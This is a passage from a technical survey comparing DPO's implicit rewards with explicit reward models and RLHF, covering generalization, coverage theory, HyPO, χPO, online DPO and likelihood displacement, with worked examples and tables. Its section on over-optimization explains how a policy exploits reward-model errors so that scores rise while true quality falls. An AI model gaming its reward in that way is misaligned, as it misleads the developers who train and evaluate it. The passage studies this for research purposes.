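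The implicit reward's advantage in new domains is harder to explain, and Razin and colleagues leave the question open. Earlier results from Lin and colleagues, who tested Gemma-2B on RewardBench's reasoning section (mathematics and code), don't consistently show this advantage. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model was right 83.0% of the time and the implicit one 71.7%, the opposite of the result in the table. After training on Chatbot Arena data, the implicit model was right 73.6% of the time and the explicit one 62.0%.

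When a reward model guides RL, the size of the gap between its scores matters as well as its accuracy. If it gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy writes, the policy gradient is close to zero and training slows down. In all six tests, the explicit models left a larger gap between the two responses in a pair, after correction for differences in scale. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the average gap was 1.01 standard deviations for the explicit models and 0.81 for the implicit models.

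### How a higher reward for one response can lower a paraphrase's

To explain these results, Razin and colleagues calculated how one gradient step on a preference pair changes the reward of another response. They simplified the problem by freezing the hidden representations, so only the linear head or the token matrix could change.

Suppose a prompt asks for a one-word answer, and in the training pair "Yes" is the chosen response and "No" is the rejected one. "Sure" and "Never" are also possible answers but don't appear in the data. All four words start out equally likely, and β is 1. Each answer's hidden representation has two numbers, and the first mostly measures agreement.

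| Response | Hidden representation | Explicit reward after the step | Implicit reward after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (chosen) | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| No (rejected) | (−1, 0) | −1.00 | −1.24 |
| Sure | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Never | (−0.9, 0.3) | −0.90 | −0.24 |

A step on the explicit model adds a multiple of $h(\text{Yes})-h(\text{No})$ to the linear head. Here the head becomes (1, 0), which gives a high score to any response that expresses agreement. In general, for a small learning rate η, the reward of another response $z$ changes by

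$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(z)=\eta\,g\;h(z)\cdot\big(h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big)$$

where $g$ is a positive weight that shrinks as the model learns the pair, and the prompt is left out of the notation. The particular words in $z$ have no effect except through the representation.

A training step on the implicit model raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", here by 1 each. No other logit changes, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, and the sum that normalizes the probabilities cancels out of that difference. But the probabilities must still sum to one, so the other answers' probabilities change too. "Yes" rises from 25% to 53% and "No" falls to 7%, while "Sure" and "Never" both fall to 20%. The reward of "Sure" falls even though it means the same as the chosen answer, and it is still equal to the reward of "Never".

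Razin and colleagues prove that, if the training responses are single tokens, the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, however long it trains and however good its hidden representations are. With enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every pair that the widest-margin separator of the training data ranks correctly. The theorem assumes frozen representations, a small enough learning rate, and that both models can rank all the training pairs correctly. It concerns new responses, not new prompts. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can generalize well to new prompts when the responses stay the same.

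The single-token case explains accuracy at the level of guessing, but not the 2% in the agreement experiment. For that, the responses need to be longer. The implicit reward of a response $z$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta r_{\text{implicit}}(z)\approx\eta\,g\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}(y_w)\;h^z_i\cdot h^w_j-\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}(y_l)\;h^z_i\cdot h^l_j\Big]$$

where $h^z_i$ is the representation just before the $i$-th token of $z$, and $h^w_j$ and $h^l_j$ are the representations just before the $j$-th token of the chosen and rejected responses. The dot products measure how similar the two contexts are. In the explicit model, similarity to the chosen response always raises the reward. Here, each similarity has a coefficient that can be negative:

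$$\rho_{ij}(y)=\mathbb{1}[z_i=y_j]-p_j(z_i)-q_i(y_j)+\sum_s q_i(s)\,p_j(s)$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise, $q_i$ is the model's next-token distribution at that point in $z$, and $p_j$ is the distribution at that point in the training response.

Suppose the model gives "Yes" and "Sure" a probability of 45% each in both contexts and spreads the rest thinly over other tokens. If both responses continue with "Yes", the coefficient is about 0.5, and similarity to the chosen response raises the reward as it should. If one continues with "Yes" and the other with "Sure", the coefficient is about −0.5. If the other continues with a very unlikely word instead, it is only about −0.05. So the negative effect is strongest between words that could easily replace each other, as the words in a paraphrase often can.

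Midway through a response that expresses agreement, the hidden representation is probably more similar to those of other agreeing responses than to those of disagreeing ones. Suppose the chosen response agrees and the rejected one disagrees, an agreeing paraphrase has a similarity of 1 with the chosen response and 0.2 with the rejected one, and both coefficients are −0.5. The paraphrase's reward then changes in proportion to −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or −0.4. For a disagreeing paraphrase, the similarities are reversed and the change is +0.4, so training on the original responses has taught the model the wrong ranking of the paraphrases.

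Razin and colleagues trained the whole network in all the experiments, so the hidden representations could change. The calculation doesn't account for those changes, but its predictions still held in the agreement experiment. They also ruled out two simpler explanations for the gap. It remained when they trained explicit models on the representations of all the tokens in a response, and when they removed the reference policy from the implicit reward.

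Another kind of reward model, the generative reward model, receives the prompt and the response, followed by a question such as whether the answer is correct. The reward is the probability of the token "Yes". Like the implicit reward, this is based on token probability, but the token is the same whatever words the response contains. Razin and colleagues find that generative reward models behave like explicit ones. The weakness of implicit reward models therefore seems to come from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own words.

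### Ranking correct answers without being able to produce them

An older explanation for the gap is that producing a good response is harder than recognizing one, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. An implicit reward is computed from a policy's probabilities, so raising a response's reward means raising its probability. An implicit model seemingly has to learn to write correct answers in order to recognize them, while an explicit model only has to recognize them.

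Razin and colleagues prove that this reasoning is wrong. Call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if every correct response scores at least δ higher than every incorrect one. To build an implicit reward with this property, take the reference policy, multiply the probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and rescale. Rescaling changes all the implicit rewards for a prompt by the same amount, so every correct response scores exactly δ more than every incorrect one. The total probability of a correct answer satisfies

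$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x)\le e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x)$$

The implicit reward measures how far a response's probability has moved from the reference policy, so a response can have a high reward and still be extremely unlikely. Suppose the reference policy generates a correct answer once in a billion tries, and β and δ are both 0.1. The new policy then succeeds less than three times in a billion, even though its implicit reward ranks every pair correctly. If the margin δ is raised to 1 with β still at 0.1, the limit rises to about one success in 45,000 tries, but the policy is still nearly useless for generating answers.

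The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that gradient descent will find it. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every network. Each prompt described a network with such a cycle. The chosen response listed the points in an order that forms a cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that doesn't.

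Both kinds of reward model were trained from Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. Both ranked all the training pairs correctly. On new pairs, the implicit model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%. When asked to produce cycles in networks, the implicit model found none, even for networks in the training set.

The task also avoids the weakness with paraphrases, because the chosen and rejected responses contain the same labels in different orders and the test responses have the same format as the training ones. The result is therefore good evidence that an implicit reward can verify without generating, but it doesn't show that implicit rewards are generally as accurate as explicit ones. The task also tests only ranking, whereas DPO's users want the policy to produce good answers. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may still explain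 differences between policies trained with DPO and RLHF.

### How many comparisons each model needs

Limited data could favor explicit reward models for a different reason. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO in a task where an explicit model can learn a simple reward directly, while DPO has to learn a more complicated function that gives the same preferences.

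Every response in the task has two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and the network describes each token with $d$ numerical features, $\psi$. The true reward is

$$r(a,b)=\beta\,w\cdot\psi(a)+\beta\,\big(\psi_1(b)+v\cdot\psi(a)\big)$$

The first part belongs to the first token, and only $k$ of its $d$ weights $w$ are nonzero. The second part belongs to the second token, but its features also carry information about the first token through $v$, whose entries are mostly nonzero.

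An explicit model adds the two parts, so for the first token it has to learn only the sparse weights $w$. A policy must turn its scores for the second token into probabilities that sum to one. The term $v\cdot\psi(a)$ is the same for every possible second token, so it cancels, and the policy must account for it when choosing the first token. That requires the weights $w+v$, which are not sparse. Here, the soft value function makes the policy's target depend on what follows each token.

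Shi and colleagues measure error as the average squared difference between the true and learned reward gaps on the training pairs. With $n$ comparisons, they prove that

$$\text{explicit error}\lesssim\frac{k\log d}{n},\qquad\text{DPO error}\gtrsim\frac{d}{n}$$

up to constant factors. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, $k\log d$ is about 69. If the unknown constants are 1, the explicit model needs about 690,000 comparisons to reach an error of 0.0001, and DPO needs 10 million. The advantage depends heavily on how sparse the reward is. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement by Yao, He and Gastpar in which a good reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 1,000 features, that would reduce DPO's disadvantage from a factor of 14 to a factor of about 2 to 3.5.

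The theorem also needs some unusual assumptions:

- Both models already know the correct weights for the second token.
- In every training response, the second token repeats the first.
- The reference policy gives the second token the same distribution whatever the first token was.
- The lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, apart from logarithmic factors.
- The explicit model learns with a method that considers only weights with at most $k$ nonzero entries.

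The last assumption is the most important because ordinary reward model training has no such restriction. If both models minimized the usual loss in this task, they would learn identical reward gaps, since each would fit $d$ free weights to the same features. The explicit model's advantage comes entirely from a method that exploits sparsity, and searching through all sparse sets of weights is generally impractical.

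Shi and colleagues also analyze a practical alternative that penalizes the absolute size of the weights and guarantees an error of at most order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. In the example with 10 million comparisons, this guarantee is 0.0026, worse than DPO's 0.0001. The method may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that it beats DPO at the sample sizes where DPO's lower bound applies.

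A second theorem extends the comparison to the trained policies but gives weaker support for RLHF. The upper bound on RLHF's loss of value shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the lower bound on DPO's loss shrinks as $1/n$. With enough data, DPO's lower bound drops below RLHF's upper bound, and the theorem no longer shows that RLHF does better.

Razin and colleagues object that the result relies on a nonstandard form of reward model and on an estimation method tailored to the true reward. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that both are specific to the task and that the proof doesn't extend directly to three or more tokens, but they argue that the soft value function causes the same problem in longer responses.

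They also tested the effect of sample size with real text. They trained GPT-2-large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, once with labels for the better answer and once with labels for the safer one. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training data. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards on both kinds of label.

This agrees with the theorem's prediction but doesn't confirm the mechanism. None of the models used a method designed for sparse rewards, so the theorem's proof doesn't apply to them. The same pattern could appear if the models depend on particular words, because a small dataset leaves more of the test vocabulary unseen. Varying both the number of pairs and the overlap in wording between training and test responses could help distinguish the two explanations.

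### Scores on RMGAP

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can adjust to what a particular user wants. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four responses to the same task in different styles, and prompts that each call for one of them. In one item, about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse legal definition suits someone drafting court documents, and a long, chatty explanation suits someone preparing a workshop for teenagers. The "pairs" column gives the share of comparisons in which a model prefers the suitable response to another one, and the last column gives the share of prompts for which it ranks the suitable response first.

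| Model | Type | Pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Tülu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tülu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |
| Guessing | – | 50.0% | 25.0% |

Most of the explicit models did better than the two implicit ones, but RM-Mistral-7B did no better than guessing. These are existing models trained on different data, so the scores don't measure how much the form of the reward matters. The two Tülu models are a closer comparison because they share the same base model, but Zhou and Li did not retrain them on a common set of pairs.

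The benchmark also measures how often a model gives the same ranking for three phrasings of a prompt. Tülu-3-8B-DPO did so 58.8% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the much more accurate Skywork model. High consistency can be a bad sign here, since a model that ignored the prompt would always be consistent and score exactly 50% on pairs. The result does not contradict Razin and colleagues, because their explanation concerns the wording of responses and RMGAP rewords only the prompts.

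## Responses the preference data do not cover

A preference dataset contains a tiny share of the responses a language model could give. The DPO loss depends only on the policy's probabilities for those responses, so it is the same however the policy distributes the rest of its probability. The RL stage of RLHF samples responses from the policy itself and penalizes those that have become much more likely than they were under the reference policy.

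### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 1. Annotators have compared only A and B, and chose A two thirds of the time. The reference policy gives C once in 1,000 tries.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Close | 0.666 | 0.333 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| Distant | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.970 | 6.6 |

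As in the earlier case where annotators compared only A and B, the labels don't determine how likely a policy should be to give C. The close and distant policies therefore have the same DPO loss, even though the distant policy almost always gives C, which no annotator has judged.

The KL penalty in RLHF easily distinguishes the two policies. The divergence is the average log ratio over the policy's own responses, and 97% of the distant policy's responses are C, each with a log ratio of 6.9. A few samples are enough to reveal the problem. A developer who sampled from the reference policy instead would need about 1,000 responses to see C once, and a developer who looked only at the preference pairs would never see it.

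In this small example, the developer could also notice that A and B together have only 3% of the probability left. This check is much less useful for a real language model, where the training responses to a prompt have almost no probability to begin with. Gradient training can also lower the probabilities of chosen responses for other reasons.

### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the difference between offline and online methods through coverage. They assume that the preference pairs come from the reference policy. Global coverage holds with constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ if every policy π satisfies

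$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}$$

where the maximum runs over all prompts that can occur and all responses. In the example the constant is 1,000, because a policy that always gives C makes it 1,000 times as likely as before. If the policy can be any distribution, the constant is at least the number of possible responses, which is astronomically large for a language model.

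Local coverage, or KL-ball coverage, requires the same kind of limit only for policies near the reference. For every finite ε, there must be a constant $C_\varepsilon$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]\le\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_\varepsilon$$

In the example, $C_\varepsilon$ is about 37 for ε = 0.1 and about 220 for ε = 1. It reaches the global value of 1,000 at ε = 6.9, where the ball first includes the policy that always gives C.

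Song and colleagues then assume that the learned reward is accurate on average over the reference policy's responses. Let $e$ be its mean squared error there, and let $J$ be the RLHF objective with the true reward. For DPO, the learned reward is the implicit one. They prove that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{e}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})=O\big(C_\varepsilon\sqrt{e}\big)\ \text{ with }\ \varepsilon=\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

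provided that the reward model's scores in RLHF always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$.

The two proofs are nearly the same. Each method returns the best policy for its learned reward, so that policy can be worse than $\pi^*$ only if the learned reward is wrong about how responses from $\pi^*$ compare with responses from the trained policy. The learned reward is known to be accurate only on the reference policy's responses. If a policy gives some response $C$ times as often as the reference does, an error on that response counts $C$ times as much. The comparison involves one response from each policy, so the mean squared error can grow by a factor of $C^2$, and its square root by a factor of $C$.

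### The counterexample for DPO

Song and colleagues also prove that DPO needs global coverage. If the reference policy never gives response C, the optimal policy never does either, because any probability on C would make the KL divergence infinite.

If a policy's implicit rewards for A and B are both 0.01 lower than the optimal policy's, then at β = 0.1 it gives each response $e^{-0.1}$ times the probability that the optimal policy does, or about 10% less. The lost probability goes to C, the only other response. The implicit reward has a mean squared error of only 0.0001 on the reference policy's responses, but the policy scores minus infinity on the RLHF objective. Because the two errors are equal, the reward gap between A and B is exactly right, and the DPO loss is at its minimum.

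This counterexample has accurate rewards and ordinary, noisy preferences, whereas earlier ones relied on very large reward errors or on annotators who always agree. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, whose loss also fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of A and B.

A language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the infinite penalty can't occur in practice. But if the reference probability of C were $10^{-100}$, the misplaced 10% would still lower the objective by about 2.2, more than the maximum reward if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A more serious limitation is that the proof shows that a bad policy can fit the data, but not that gradient training, which starts from the reference policy, would find it.

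### What bounded rewards contribute

RLHF would fail in the same way if its reward model could give C an arbitrarily high score. Song and colleagues rule this out by assuming bounded scores, on the grounds that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards during RL.

A bound on the learned reward limits how far RLHF can move the policy from the reference policy. Since RLHF can always keep the reference policy, any other policy it returns must gain at least as much learned reward as it loses to the KL penalty. The gain can't exceed $2R'$, so the KL divergence can't exceed $2R'/\beta$. DPO has no such limit, because its implicit reward grows with the log of the probability ratio and the loss doesn't constrain that ratio outside the data. If developers could discard every policy with a divergence above $2R'/\beta$ before running DPO, it would have the same guarantee as RLHF.

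However, the guarantee may be weak at ordinary settings. With $R'=1$ and β = 0.1, the divergence can be as high as 20. In the three-response example, every possible policy lies within that distance, so local coverage is as strict a requirement as global coverage. Even a small divergence can allow a huge probability ratio. If a policy gives some response 5% of the time and the reference gives it once in ten billion tries, the divergence is only about 1, but the ratio is 500 million. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can be exponentially large, but assume that it is reasonably small. They prove that RLHF's bound is never worse than DPO's, which is weaker than proving that RLHF does well.

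### Similar responses as a form of coverage

A network can sometimes score an unseen response correctly because the response resembles ones in the data. Suppose the data compare only A and B, and the network can only represent rewards in which C is as far above B as B is above A. If the network learns that B is better than A by 1, it must also score C above B by 1. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO then moves to probabilities of about 0.09 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.67 for C. Both responses in the data become less likely, while C becomes twice as likely. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether C is in fact the best response.

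Song and colleagues prove that DPO can find the best response this way even when it never appears in the data. They also ran a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 shared features, in which annotators compared only the first 50. Both online RL and DPO made the best response more likely, although it wasn't among those 50. In a second simulation, the responses had no features in common and half of them were missing from the data. DPO still raised the average probability of the missing responses, although nothing in the data indicated whether they were good.

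The ratio of probabilities may therefore overstate how much data a neural network needs. The dataset only needs to cover the features that determine the reward, but nobody knows how to check whether it does for a large language model.

### Over-optimization

Fresh samples show how far the policy has moved, but they don't correct the reward model. In the three-response example, suppose every response has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives C a score of 1. Since the reference policy rarely gives C, the mean squared error is only 0.001. The best policy for this reward model gives C 0.3% of the time at β = 1 and 96% of the time at β = 0.1. In the second case, the RL stage samples C constantly, but every sample gets the same wrong score. The learned objective rises from 0 to 0.31, while the true objective falls from 0 to −0.64.

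Researchers call this over-optimization. The policy's reward-model scores keep improving while its real quality gets worse. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, point out that it affects both RLHF and DPO. Unlike ordinary overfitting, it may not show up in held-out comparisons from the same source. The reward model in the example would do well on held-out pairs because very few of them would contain C.

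Song and colleagues argue that their theorem explains why online methods are less prone to exploiting reward errors. The explanation holds for the comparison with a method like DPO, which can drift without restraint, but a policy trained online can still exploit a reward model that is confidently wrong about rare responses. New labels on the policy's own responses would fix the error in the example. Without them, a developer can only make the policy more cautious where the data are sparse.

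### HyPO: adding fresh samples to DPO

Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), proposed by Song and colleagues, keeps DPO's fixed preference pairs but adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples. (It is unrelated to the clipping method of the same name.) It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of preference pairs. It also samples responses from the current policy and uses them to estimate the gradient of the KL divergence. These samples need no labels, so HyPO needs neither the reward model nor the value network that PPO uses. In the example, the KL penalty would be lower for the close policy than for the distant one.

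Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using two sizes of the Pythia language model, and on general chat, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Task | Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.4B model | Win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Summaries, 1.4B model | KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Summaries, 2.8B model | Win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
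| Summaries, 2.8B model | KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Chat | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Chat | MT-Bench score | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The summarization results support the theory fairly well, as HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO and also produced better summaries. HyPO still moved a long way from the reference, with a divergence of 49 on summaries of at most 53 tokens, or almost 1 per token. When training continued for five passes through the data, DPO drifted further from the reference than HyPO did.

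The chat results are harder to interpret. HyPO also penalized response length in that experiment, and DPO did not, so the KL term may not explain all of HyPO's advantage. The model scored 8.10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, before any preference training, so HyPO avoided the decline that DPO caused but did not improve on the original model. Training took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 with DPO.

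HyPO also had a lower win rate than published PPO results on the summarization task, so controlling the divergence on fresh samples did not make DPO as good as RLHF. Song and colleagues conclude that their theory may not explain all the benefits of online RLHF, and suggest that explicit reward models may generalize better. That suggestion fits the lower accuracy of implicit rewards on new datasets.

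### A stronger penalty instead of fresh samples

Huang and colleagues keep training fully offline and change the penalty. In their view, the KL divergence is too weak a measure of how unreliable a reward model becomes as the policy moves away from the data. They use the average probability ratio instead of the average log ratio:

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

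Apart from a constant shift and scale, $C^\pi$ is the chi-squared divergence. In the example, $C^\pi$ is 1.1 for the close policy and 941 for the distant one, while the KL divergences are 0.06 and 6.6. Huang and colleagues prove that if a reward model has mean squared error $e$ on the reference policy's responses, its average error on $\pi$'s responses is at most about $\sqrt{C^\pi e}$. Penalizing $C^\pi$ is therefore a form of pessimism, because it penalizes the policy most where the learned reward is least trustworthy.

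Their method, χPO, penalizes both the chi-squared and the KL divergence. The KL part is there because a chi-squared penalty alone can set probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation that turns a reward into a policy. Repeating that derivation with both penalties gives the DPO loss with one change:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\phi\big(\rho(y_w)\big)-\beta\phi\big(\rho(y_l)\big)\Big),\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z$$

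where ρ is again the probability ratio. DPO uses $\log z$ in place of φ. χPO also clips the difference inside the sigmoid to the range that true rewards allow. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a response about 22,000 times as likely as before. With the chi-squared term the limit is roughly 11, up to a constant factor.

Given $n$ comparisons, χPO's average reward falls short of any chosen policy's by at most about $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is that policy's $C^\pi$. This bound leaves out factors for the range of the rewards and the size of the policy class. The data have to cover only the policy the developer wants to match, a condition called single-policy coverage. Known guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. The χPO guarantee requires tuning β to $C$, which developers don't know in advance. A fixed β gives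 a weaker bound of about $C/\sqrt n$.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the penalty with an example. The data contain $n=100$ comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe response (true reward 0.5) half the time, a good one (reward 1) and a bad one (reward 0) 0.5% of the time each, and a useless one (reward 0) the rest of the time. There is a fair chance that neither the good nor the bad response appears in the data. If so, swapping their rewards fits the labels equally well, and the learned reward for the bad response may be 1.

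| Policy | Safe response | Bad response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| DPO, β = 0.22 | 83% | 8% | 0.42 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

These figures come from solving for the optimal policies directly. At β = 0.1, DPO is worse than the reference policy. A larger β recovers most of the loss in this simple case, but Huang and colleagues give a more complex construction in which no β gives DPO a comparable guarantee. Exact RLHF with the same learned reward and the same β would return the same policy as DPO, so sampling from the policy wouldn't help here.

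χPO's loss on the training pairs is also silent about unseen responses. In the original three-response example, many different probabilities for C are compatible with the same loss. The guarantee depends on a further assumption, that implicit rewards differ by no more than a fixed amount across all responses. If that amount is 2 and β is 0.1, a policy can't give C more than about 2% of the time. The same limit on DPO's implicit reward would still allow 97%, because the logarithm grows so slowly. In a real training run, though, the clipping applies only to pairs in the dataset, and nothing enforces the assumption elsewhere.

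Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They reported win rates against a baseline, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

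χPO and DPO performed about equally at the usual setting of one training pass and β = 0.05, but χPO was much more robust to long training and a small β. Part of this robustness comes from using the same β for both methods, which imposes a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO. The experiment shows that χPO is easier to tune safely, but not that its best model is better than DPO's. It did not include an RLHF run.

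Pessimism also has limits in theory. Adding to DPO an SFT loss on the reference policy's responses, as several other researchers had proposed, does not give single-policy coverage for general policy classes. And if preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, Huang and colleagues prove that no offline method can guarantee good results from single-policy coverage alone. For Bradley-Terry preferences, *SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO rather than DPO to private and corrupted labels, because χPO has a weaker coverage requirement.

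### Coverage that improves during online DPO

The results so far treat coverage as a fixed property of the reference policy. In online DPO, each round of data comes from a newer policy, so coverage can change. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this change for policies that reweight the reference policy using a fixed set of features. It measures coverage by how much a policy's responses vary along each combination of features, compared with those of the optimal policy.

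Let $r_k$ be an upper limit on the distance between the policy's weights and the optimal weights before round $k$. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage constant of any policy within distance $r$ of the optimum. With $n$ newly labelled pairs per round, and leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$r_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

A policy closer to the optimum has better coverage, so its responses make the next round of comparisons more informative, which brings the policy closer still. Ordinary online DPO does this without a special method for exploring unusual responses.

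To bring the weights within a distance $\epsilon$ of the optimum, an offline method needs at least about $C/\epsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case, where $C$ is the coverage constant at the starting distance $R$. Online DPO needs about the larger of $R^2/\epsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\epsilon)$. If $C$ is 10,000, $R$ is 5, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the unknown constants are set to 1, that is about 1,000,000 comparisons offline and 39,000 online. Both methods need at least about $C$ comparisons to get started. If the reference policy almost never gives a good response, online DPO can't learn from it either.

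Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution chosen to spread evenly over the features. In theory, this removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds. But it requires solving an optimization problem over all responses to every prompt, which is not feasible for a language model.

In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, offline DPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 after three passes. Online DPO scored 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after its three rounds. The improvement across rounds fits the theory, but the online run also received new labels each round, so better coverage is not the only possible explanation.

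The reference policy has to stay fixed across rounds. If each round measures divergence from the previous policy instead, exact optimization multiplies the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ every round, and the policy eventually gives only the highest-scoring response. REBEL, an online method that updates its reference this way, peaked at 43.8% after three rounds in the same experiment and fell to 42.9% after five.

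The theory of Kim and colleagues assumes that every new label reflects people's true preferences. Their experiments, like most online DPO in practice, used a reward model as the annotator. As they acknowledge, the policy then converges to the reward model's preferences, which include its mistakes about responses that its training data did not cover.

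## Same optimum, different path: what gradient training does

The proof that DPO and RLHF are equivalent assumes that both reach their optimum. A real run usually stops well short of it, so the resulting model depends on what each gradient step does. A DPO step can change the policy in ways that don't affect the loss.

### What the DPO gradient controls

Rafailov and colleagues write the gradient of the DPO loss on one preference pair as

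$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_l)-s_\theta(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

where $s_\theta$ is the implicit reward. The sigmoid is the weight that shrinks as the policy learns the pair. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can make the model degenerate. The bracket gives the direction of the step, which combines a push up on the chosen response with a push down on the rejected one.

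As with the close and distant policies earlier, the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so it can decrease while both responses become less likely.

The two pushes can also interfere with each other. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the two gradients in the bracket. A small step changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\propto\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad\Delta\log\pi(y_l)\propto g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2$$

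The gap between them grows by $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, and a larger gap lowers the loss. But if $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$, the chosen response becomes less likely and the rejected one falls even faster. This can happen when both responses depend on mostly the same weights and the rejected one is more sensitive to them. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) credits Yuan and colleagues with identifying this coupling, which they call gradient entanglement.

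### How a chosen response loses probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of chosen responses while the loss improves. The lost probability has to go to other responses. The paper calls the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

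Suppose a model must say whether it agrees with a statement, and its only possible answers are "No" (chosen), "Never" (rejected) and "Yes". Each word's row in the token matrix is a single number that measures agreement: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes". Training changes only the hidden representation, a single number that is multiplied by each word's value to give its logit. DPO moves the hidden representation in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is −1 − (−2) = 1. This direction is towards agreement, so the update also favours "Yes".

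| Hidden representation | Never | No | Yes | DPO loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.69 |
| Raised by 1 | 2% | 51% | 47% | 0.31 |
| Raised by 2 | 0.2% | 13% | 87% | 0.13 |

The loss falls throughout, and the model ends up giving the opposite of the chosen answer. In a real network the token matrix changes too, and that part of the update raises the chosen word, as in the earlier example where "Yes" rose from 25% to 53%. With one-word answers, displacement occurs when the change in the hidden representation outweighs it. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen word falls faster the larger this quantity is:

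$$W_w\cdot W_l+\sum_{z\neq y_w,\,y_l}\pi(z)\;W_z\cdot(W_w-W_l)$$

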